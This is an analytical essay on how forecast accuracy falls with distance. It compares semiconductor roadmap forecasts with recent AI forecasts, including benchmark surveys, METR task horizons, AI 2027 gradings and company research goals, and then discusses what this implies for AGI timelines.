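Real parts are not independent. A recession delays many suppliers together, and one advance in lithography can help several processes. If ten parts each had an 80% chance of success and all succeeded or failed together, the chance that all ten would succeed would be 80%, not 11%. Companies also react to delays. Flamm describes how the roadmap process directed research towards likely "showstoppers", so a part that fell behind attracted more money than one on schedule.

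Substitutes make an even larger difference. The table assumes that the industry has either one or two independent ways to supply each part.

| Chance that each method is ready | Ten parts, one method each | Ten parts, two methods each |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 98% |
| 80% | 11% | 66% |

In lithography, existing machines could substitute for newer technology. SEMATECH's planners considered several options for 0.35-micron features in 1987, including X-rays. According to Spencer and Seidel, the industry decided only in 1994 that it could use its existing "I-line" machines, which used 365 nm ultraviolet light, for that size. It still met the 1995 date for these features. Later, Semiconductor Digest reports, machines for 193 nm light were ready well before the coatings they needed, so chip makers bought more complex masks and kept using 248 nm light. *Organizing R&D Consortia for Path Creation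 and Extension* (Sydow, Windeler and colleagues, 2012) describes extending an existing technology while building its successor as a deliberate strategy of the industry's consortia.

Some of the advances a roadmap depends on come from outside the factory and are easy to overlook. The Shape of Code's *Moore's law was a socially constructed project* (2022) says that a chip with twice as many transistors once needed twice as many engineers to design it. It estimates that chips would have stopped at about 150,000 transistors in the early 1980s if software had not taken over much of the design work. Anyone projecting line widths forward from 1975 had to assume, perhaps without noticing, that this software would appear.

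Moore's 1975 forecasts of the number of components on a chip were too high because one new type of memory failed. He expected this memory, the charge-coupled device, to keep the number doubling every year until about 1980, after which it would double every two years. But natural background radiation corrupted the data in these devices, and, as Mollick recounts, the slowdown to the two-year pace Moore had predicted came almost at once.

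Yet an entry can hold even when it has no known solution. The 1994 roadmap allowed for such gaps. According to Irei, companies were to develop the first two of its five generations largely with proven methods, while universities and government laboratories looked for ideas for the fifth. DRAM makers reached most of their distant half-pitch targets early, although the 2001 edition listed no known manufacturable solution for many of the later years. Red cells were riskiest where the industry had only one plausible way round the problem.

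### Limits, costs and fewer companies

A physical limit can end a trend within a year or two, as heat did for clock speed, but it is also easy to predict a limit too early. Semiconductor Digest complained that roadmap committees were "continually projecting the demise of optical lithography", which then outlasted several of its intended replacements. A committee that expects a limit too soon will forecast too little progress or plan for an unneeded replacement. The 2020 IRDS, as Frazzoli reports, makes a still untested prediction that lines and spaces will stop shrinking at about 7 to 8 nm around 2030, after which chip makers would stack transistors in layers.

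Rising costs take longer to make forecasts fail. Irei cites a rule that the price of a chip factory doubles every four years, and gives $14 billion for 2015. At that pace a factory would have cost $56 billion by 2023, but ICLE's more recent range is $10 to 20 billion. The 2001 ITRS also overstated the problem, at least for the years its tables covered. It found it difficult to imagine how the industry could afford the historical growth in factory costs for another 15 years, but DRAM makers reached its half-pitch forecast for 2016 more or less on time.

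Fewer companies could afford to build advanced chip factories. TSMC, which makes chips that other companies design, could keep an expensive factory busy with orders from many customers. Many companies that had made their own chips stopped building advanced factories. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel now make the most advanced logic chips, and all three buy their extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines from ASML.

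A roadmap's dates are harder to meet when an industry has fewer companies, because the ITRS counted a technology as in production once two companies had it. Suppose that each company's start date varies independently around the planned date, with a standard deviation of one year. On average, the second of ten companies to start will do so a year early, while the second of three will start on the planned date. Shrinking from ten companies to three would therefore delay the industry's date by a year even if no company became slower. Real companies share suppliers and problems, so the delay is probably smaller, but it may have contributed to the change from early to late forecasts that followed the 2011 edition.

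With fewer companies, one company's choices also matter more. When Intel's 10 nm process was three years late, customers could still buy chips of similar density from TSMC. If only one company had been left, the whole industry would have waited. Fewer companies may agree on a date more easily, but 450 mm wafers failed even though the three largest chip makers had agreed to pursue them.

### Changed measures and ambitious dates

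Some distant forecasts fail because the industry stops pursuing the quantity they predict. The 2020 IRDS, in Frazzoli's account, explains that either clock frequency or the number of transistors had to level off to keep chips from overheating. The industry limited frequency, which the roadmap calls "the sacrificial victim," although individual transistors could have supported tens of gigahertz.

Old forecasts are also hard to score when the industry has since replaced the measure they used. Gargini's estimate for the "5 nm" chips suggests that the industry met the 2011 ITRS forecast for 2020 on time, but the 2020 IRDS gives the same chips a half-pitch of 18 nm, which would put the industry a full node behind the forecast.

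Incentives can make a date too ambitious from the start. A research group seeking funding has reason to promise early results, and few people will remember a failed promise after fifteen years. People scrutinize near dates more closely. Small software companies hesitated to write programs for processors that Intel had only announced, so from about 1993 Intel shared its plans with independent analysts, who depended on subscribers and had to protect their reputation for accuracy. Intel would need the same software companies for its next processor, so it could lose their trust if it gave a false date.

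It is rarely possible to show that someone published a date they did not believe. A company with a secret lead also has an incentive to understate its progress, because it gains if its rivals plan for a later date. Most of the half-pitch forecasts were too slow, so they are poor evidence for a general habit of exaggeration.

### Gradual and sudden errors

The causes leave different patterns in the errors.

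| Cause | How the error appears | Usual direction of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated noise | Grows gradually | Too slow or too fast |
| Competition to beat a date | Grows with each node | Too slow |
| A missing part | All at once, when the part is due | Too fast |
| A physical limit | All at once | Too fast, or too slow if the expected limit does not come |
| Rising cost and fewer companies | Gradually, with jumps when a company drops out | Too fast |
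| A replaced measure | All at once | Either |
| Incentives to promise early results | Present from the start | Too fast |

An average over many forecasts can hide these patterns. If a trend has a 7% chance of breaking in any given year, it will hold for about 80% of forecasts made three years ahead, but only 34% of those made fifteen years ahead. The average success rate falls smoothly with distance, even though each failure is abrupt. The sizes of the errors are more revealing, because noise produces many moderate errors, while breaks leave most forecasts nearly right and a few badly wrong.

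The semiconductor rows show both gradual and sudden errors. The 1992 half-pitch forecasts fell further behind actual progress with each node, which is consistent with a race between memory makers. The 2001 clock speed forecast went from nearly right to clearly too high within a year.

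## AI forecasts of one to five years that have come due

AI has no industry roadmap like the ITRS, but since 2021 several forecasters have made numerical predictions of its progress for specific dates, and many of those dates have passed. The forecasts covered periods from a few months to five years. Scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) beat the forecasts more often than they fell short. Revenue, risk and public opinion were harder to predict.

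### Forecasts about one year ahead

In late 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the 421 responses. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so one might have expected them to overestimate progress.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result | Actual rise ÷ forecast rise |
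|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 72% | 88% | 81% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (simple office tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

The starting scores include o3, which OpenAI announced after the survey opened. Some respondents worked from older figures, such as 55% for SWE-bench Verified. With that baseline, the last column would show 0.8 instead of 0.6.

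The median forecast was close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts often ignored the existing trend or assumed that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and stronger models went untested, so that forecast may also have been too low. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held down scores on SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, however, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% of them, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions.

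Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its own models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, although three questions are too few to judge forecasters by. OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, so forecasts for it can't be scored.

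The most striking miss was on revenue. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the starting value, as with the ITRS's gate lengths. The survey gave $4.7 billion, which included an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the companies were at about $6.4 billion by December. Many respondents also expected revenue only to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the December figure, while actual revenue grew 4.8-fold. Respondents overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

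Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey and now works at the AI testing organisation METR, made some of the same errors. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her benchmark forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too high and her revenue forecast was much too low.

Specialists outside this group were sometimes more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median forecast of 14% for the best score in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, but GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

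The longest series of one-year forecasts comes from the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that ends with about ten predictions and grades the previous year's. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it grades 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 67% if partial hits count. Counting partial hits makes the most difference for the 2025 predictions, because two of the ten were hits and five were partial hits.

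The authors deliberately choose unlikely events, so their hit rate is a poor guide to the accuracy of one-year forecasts in general. The differences between subjects are more useful. Counting partly correct predictions as half, those made from 2018 to 2024 scored 75% on products, adoption and companies, 63% on research, 44% on hardware, and 38% on investment and geopolitics. Many misses predicted the right direction but the wrong year. In 2023, for example, the authors predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within twelve months, which turned out to be too early.

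For each of five kinds of task, Cotra named an easier goal that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of meeting in 2026, and a harder one that she gave about 20%. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her scores as of mid-August. AI systems had met the easier goals in video games and in mathematics, where several got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and probably in game design. She had found no convincing four-minute film made from a one-paragraph prompt, and no documented case of an AI system organising a child's birthday party. Of the harder goals, only writing a publishable mathematics paper had arguably been met.

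Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities may still turn out well calibrated. They imply that AI systems will meet about four of the easier goals and one of the harder ones by the end of the year, and the August count was consistent with that.

### METR's task horizon

Many recent forecasts of AI capability use METR's task horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to human completion time. The model's 50% horizon is the human completion time at which that curve crosses 50%.

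The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks as long as its horizon, so it isn't even on every one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

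In March 2025 METR reported that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It later expanded its task collection from 170 to 228 tasks and retested 14 of the models. The table gives the doubling times published in January 2026 (METR, 2026) and the growth that the new figures imply.

| Period used | Old tasks | New tasks | Growth over one year | Growth over three years |
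|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times | 48 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times | 330 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times | About 5,000 times |

All three periods end with the same models, but choosing the last period instead of the first changes a one-year forecast by a factor of almost five and a three-year forecast by a factor of about 100. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts support using the long record, unless progress had a structural break in 2024. Evidence for the break was thin at first. *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that the faster trend originally rested on six data points, and its author expected progress to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

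Some of the acceleration in the table came from measuring the same models on different tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. METR called the new task set an improvement but acknowledged that its mix of difficulty had probably changed.

Errors in the human completion times affect METR's time horizon estimates more than the trend in them. Only five of the 31 tasks estimated at eight hours or more had measured human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects all tasks equally raises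 or lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope.

A tenfold increase in the human time a task takes may also not always mean the same increase in difficulty for an AI model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI models as 30-minute tasks, and that difficulty rose steadily with length after that. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes in METR's tests, so the fastest trend in the table starts in the range where progress was easier, though horizons kept growing after models passed 30 minutes.

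In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80% chance of exceeding about 15 hours and a 20% chance of exceeding 40. By 5 March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her forecast much too conservative, though the 95% interval for the Opus 4.6 measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

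METR was having trouble measuring such capable models. Two days before Cotra's post, it had corrected a statistical mistake that inflated its recent horizon estimates. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 after the correction, compared with 5.3 hours in the January table. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Nearly all of Cotra's range lay above that limit, so the measurement became unreliable months before her forecast came due.

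METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter because it requires greater reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's median forecasts for the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026 were 3 to 3.5 hours, and a model had reached 3 hours 6 minutes by May.

Forecasts can also fail before they are due. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* revisits a forecast of models' time horizon, a measure of how hard the tasks are that they can solve without writing out their reasoning. The forecasters had used data up to April 2026 and expected a horizon of seven minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September they estimated that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was probably 15 to 40 minutes.

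Scoring forecasts before their target dates biases the record. If progress is fast, a forecast for 2028 can prove too cautious within weeks, but it can't prove too bold until 2028. The forecasts settled so far will therefore overrepresent those that were too cautious, especially at longer ranges.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models remained weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

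### AI 2027 after one and two years

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview with a co-author, explains that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. They also included specific events they considered unlikely, because a detailed story is easier to examine than a vague one, so a failed detail is weaker evidence against their judgement than a failed median forecast would be.

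The AI Futures Project graded its AI 2027 scenario in early 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) converts each measurement into a percentage of the scenario's pace, where 100% means that reality is moving as fast as the scenario. Averaged over categories, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of that pace, which the group later revised to "more like 75%". Before that revision, the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concerned computing power, which the group considered less informative than capability.

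When progress is slower than the scenario predicts, later events are delayed by more. At a constant 65% of the predicted pace, an event placed eight months after publication comes about four months late, and one placed twenty months after publication comes almost eleven months late. At a constant 75%, the delays are about three and seven months.

Individual results varied widely. In the scenario, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion, while the forecast company valuation of $500 billion came in October instead of June. Progress on METR's 80% horizon was 1.04 times as fast as in the forecasters' central trajectory, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph they had published, which contained an error.

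The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In a comment at Second Thoughts, one of the graders attributes the low score mostly to a lower estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario came out. The grader adds that revenue has since moved further ahead of the scenario.

By late 2026 the speed-up looked much closer to schedule. The AI 2027 scenario has AI making AI software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of that year. In November METR reported on an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. The main result, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that the company's models had improved on a benchmark index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts this several months ahead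 of AI 2027 and notes that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

The two figures of 1.9 measure slightly different things. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but if AI accounted for only slightly more than half of the extra speed, it would have made research about 1.5 times as fast. Outsiders also cannot fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

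The task horizon may have moved the other way. It was on the scenario's schedule after eight months and is probably well behind after twenty. To match the scenario's speed, the 80% horizon would have to reach about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. It was 3 hours 6 minutes in May, so it would have to double about every six weeks from then, twice as fast as the fastest trend in METR's January table.

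*Situational awareness a two year scorecard (2026)* assesses the eight main predictions in "Situational Awareness", an essay from June 2024. It rates three as on track, one as wrong and four as undecided. The wrong one was that openly available models would fade. The "on track" rating is generous because a prediction can receive it before its date arrives.

### Forecasts made in 2021

The oldest forecasts here date from August 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The median forecast for June 2022 was 13%, but Google's Minerva scored 50% that month. The forecasters had expected 52% in June 2025, so models nearly reached the four-year forecast within one year. The forecasters were closer on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects. They predicted 57% for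 June 2022, and the result was 68%.

That same month, Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay describing each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far (2025)* scores 35 predictions for the first three years. The grader spent about an hour and worked mostly by intuition.

| Year described | Distance | Correct | Partly correct or unclear | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
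| 2022 | About 1 year | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | About 2 years | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | About 3 years | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |

The only assessment for the last two years is Kokotajlo's own, given in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). In 2021 he expected that by 2025 companies would lose interest in simply making models bigger and would let them work longer on each answer, with several copies checking one another. He also expected 2026 to be the year of the AI assistant. Both forecasts look good. To make them, he asked what the "obvious next step" would be for existing technology, much as chip makers could name a future transistor because a laboratory had already built it.

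He wrongly expected companies to train assistants on games such as Diplomacy, but they used programming, mathematics and web research instead. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he expected AI to beat people at Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but both happened in late 2022.

Kokotajlo's forecasts were less accurate on some of AI's consequences. He overestimated how quickly companies would build new chip factories, and he expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political worlds by 2026. He says he was probably wrong about propaganda, but that nobody outside the platforms has good data on it. He underestimated adoption, forecasting hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users in 2026, when by his account there are already billions.

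### Company goals

AI companies publish goals that resemble Intel's or TSMC's process roadmaps, and they too usually judge for themselves whether they have met them. In October 2025 OpenAI set goals of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

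OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released in November, estimates how often the company's agents (AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks) complete real research tasks on their own.

| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Working alone, the agents still failed at most tasks that would take a person half a day to a day. This does not contradict the announcement, because an intern works under direction, but the goal would have been much harder to meet if it had required working alone. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. As with the start of "production" at a chip maker, whether the forecast counts as met depends largely on how the company defines its goal.

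Anthropic's most ambitious forecast, powerful AI by early 2027, will come due soon. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6% chance under its own, more precise definition of powerful AI.

### Test scores and real work

OpenAI's figures allow a rough comparison between benchmark tasks and real ones. Fitting a logistic curve, the shape METR uses, to the two success rates for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Both are far below the 16 hours at which METR's tasks stopped being reliable in May, but the implied doubling time of about five months is within the range of METR's trends.

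At 80% success, the same curves give a horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which is hardly any growth. These values lie well outside the measured range and could easily be wrong, but they agree with Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's real 80% horizon has grown far more slowly than METR's trend or AI 2027 implies. The range of work the agents can do seems to have grown faster than their reliability at any of it. METR cautions that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that its testers probably take longer than someone who already knows the project.

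Naam treats the real-world data as a correction to the forecasts, but the investigation at Anthropic shows that a forecast's accuracy can depend heavily on the measure. Employees estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's models improved only 1.9 times as fast.

Benchmarks are usually easier to forecast than real-world outcomes because they have a fixed scale, a published history and often a maximum score. Forecasts of real-world growth were too low for revenue and chatbot use, and too high for propaganda, chip factories and public concern. The State of AI Report did better on products and companies than on research. Its forecasts could draw on what companies were already selling, whereas the AI Digest respondents had to guess how far revenue would depart from its past growth.

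### Whether distance made the forecasts worse

These forecasts cannot show how quickly accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead. The one-year MATH forecast from 2021 missed by more than any of the one-year benchmark forecasts from late 2024. The longer forecasts also cover different subjects, and their authors graded many of them.

Kokotajlo's essay comes closest to a fair test, because one person made all the predictions at the same time and one grader scored the first three years. The share of correct predictions fell from 78% after one year to 44% after three. But if the predictions for both years were equally likely to come true, chance would still produce a fall at least that large about one time in nine. To detect a real difference of this size four times out of five, a grader would need about 30 independent predictions for each year. The essay has 9 for the first year and 16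 for the third, and they are not independent, since each year of the story builds on the one before.

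## What distance does to forecasts of advanced AI

The difficulty of forecasting far ahead supports wider ranges of dates for advanced AI more than it supports later dates. Advanced AI here usually means artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, although forecasters define it in very different ways. People who distrust dates for it often argue that forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look, and that advanced AI is a long way off, so any date for it deserves little confidence. This argument is partly right about long forecasts, but it assumes that advanced AI is a long way off, which is the question in dispute.

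### The argument step by step

The records of chip forecasts, disk drive forecasts and futurists fit the claim that accuracy falls, on average, with distance. But distant forecasts mostly failed when a trend broke or when they depended on something nobody had yet made work. If AGI is a long way off, confidence in its forecast date would be lower for the same reasons.

Forecasters disagree about whether AGI is distant, so its distance is harder to use as a reason to doubt a forecast. A 2026 forecast that AGI will arrive in 2028 covers two years, while a forecast that it will not arrive before 2045 covers nineteen, since it rules out every year in between. If accuracy falls with distance, that weakens the second forecast more. A sceptic may have good reasons to reject 2028, such as a necessary invention that nobody has made, but rejecting it because AGI is distant assumes the point in dispute.

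In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published work on AI. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% of respondents thought AGI already existed, 44% expected it within five years and 4% thought it impossible. The sample is too small to show much about what researchers in general think.

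Suppose, though, that AGI really is about twenty years away. A forecaster sees a two-in-three chance that the wait will be within a factor of 1.5 of that, or between 13 and 30 years. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of AGI within five years is about 3 in 10,000. The forecaster then reads about the poor record of twenty-year forecasts and widens the factor to 2.5, making the likely range 8 to 50 years. Trusting the distant date less leaves the median at twenty years but raises the chance of AGI within five years to about 1 in 15.

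When the median is near, though, most of the extra uncertainty has to go into later years, because AGI cannot arrive in the past. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", which it defines as AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A member of the group explained to a reader that the uncertainty about this date spreads over more years on the late side, partly because growth in computing power and research staff slows further ahead.

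Two of the group's forecasters have adjusted for this by hand. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead used the model to estimate the chance of an automated coder, and it produced 70% by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. He found that too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for unknown errors. Eli Lifland had made a similar correction to an older model, moving its date from December 2028 to 2030 for a slightly stronger milestone, and he now thinks the later date looks better. Uncertainty can therefore justify some delay in a near forecast, but forecasters have to judge how much.

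### From a trend to a milestone

A forecast of when AI will reach a milestone such as an automated coder can be wrong even if the measured trend in task horizons continues exactly as expected. This is because somebody has to guess which task horizon (2,000 hours, for example) corresponds to the milestone.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% task horizon of about 12 hours. The targets are a working month, about 167 hours, and a working year, about 2,000 hours. The number of doublings needed to reach each target is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target to 12 hours. The table uses the fastest and slowest doubling times that METR published in January.

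| Target | Doublings from 12 hours | At 89 days each | At 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (one working month) | 3.8 | 0.9 years, early 2027 | 2.0 years, early 2028 |
| 2,000 hours (one working year) | 7.4 | 1.8 years, late 2027 | 4.0 years, early 2030 |
| 6,000 hours (three working years) | 9.0 | 2.2 years, spring 2028 | 4.8 years, late 2030 |

The choice of doubling time moves the first date by about a year and the last by more than two and a half years. Yet all six dates would fall within the near-term columns of an ITRS table, so anyone who accepts the trend and one of these thresholds is making a short-range forecast.

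However, the trend has to continue far beyond the evidence. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), the tasks behind its original horizon estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. A working year is 250 times as long as an eight-hour task.

The threshold is even less certain than the trend. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut the task horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He used the stricter 80% horizon, but dividing any target by three removes 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by five months at 89 days a doubling and by ten months at 196 days. This shift came from his new opinion about what the milestone requires and did not depend on any growth in the horizon.

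Kokotajlo also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. In a simple extrapolation from an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, the best value in April, the faster doubling brings the date forward by about eighteen months and the lower threshold by about six, to the second half of 2029. His own median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, about a year earlier than the extrapolation, presumably because his model allows the doubling time to shrink.

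Other forecasters' dates have also moved more than the trend did. In the LessWrong discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader pointed out that one forecaster had brought their median date for fully automated AI research forward by two years, while the extrapolated date for month-long tasks had moved by only about six months.

A long horizon on one kind of task may also be weak evidence of how close the milestone is. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It gives just under a 30% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, up from about 15%. The post thus predicts that AI will pass the 2,000-hour threshold on these tasks within months, but probably not reach the milestone in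 the following two years.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project was unsure which task horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. It now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no gain, so the forecasters assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The table varies today's uplift and keeps his other two values.

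| Uplift in August 2026 | Source of the estimate | Doublings needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 4.2 | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff | 2.7 | Autumn 2027 |

With this measure, the threshold matters much less. Raising it from 20 to 32, the value in the group's full model, adds less than four months. But the starting value now matters a great deal, and nobody has measured it well. METR thought its study underestimated the gain, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Staff surveys may overestimate it. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster.

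A third method, based on AI companies' revenue, gave dates similar to those from the other two, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the same three people chose the inputs for every method, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed what they already believed.

Forecasts of advanced AI also differ in which event they date. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, distinguish the first system with a given ability from its wide use and from its measurable effect on the economy. US factories took two to four decades to become much more productive with electricity, whereas ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work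 jobs by 2034, and a 50% chance that it will actually be doing half of them less than ten years after it gains that ability. Distance is a stronger reason to doubt a date for when AI will do these jobs than for when it will be able to, because its use also depends on employers and regulators.

### How distant dates have moved

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times about "high-level machine intelligence". Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) uses this term for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of the fourth round, which the group conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

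An older survey, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), set a lower bar. It asked in 2012 and 2013 about machines that could carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) instead requires AGI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

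| Forecasters | Event | Year with even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents | Machines can do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 to 2050 (asked in 2012 and 2013) |
| AI Impacts' respondents | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 (asked in 2016), 2059 (2022), 2047 (2023), 2042 (2024) |
| AI Impacts' respondents | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2164 (2022), 2116 (2023), 2098 (2024) |
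| Metaculus users | AI passes the website's own tests for AGI | About 2070 (2020), 2033 (early 2026) |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 (2026) |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 (around the start of 2026), mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Lifland | Automated coder | Early 2032 (around the start of 2026), mid-2030 (April 2026) |

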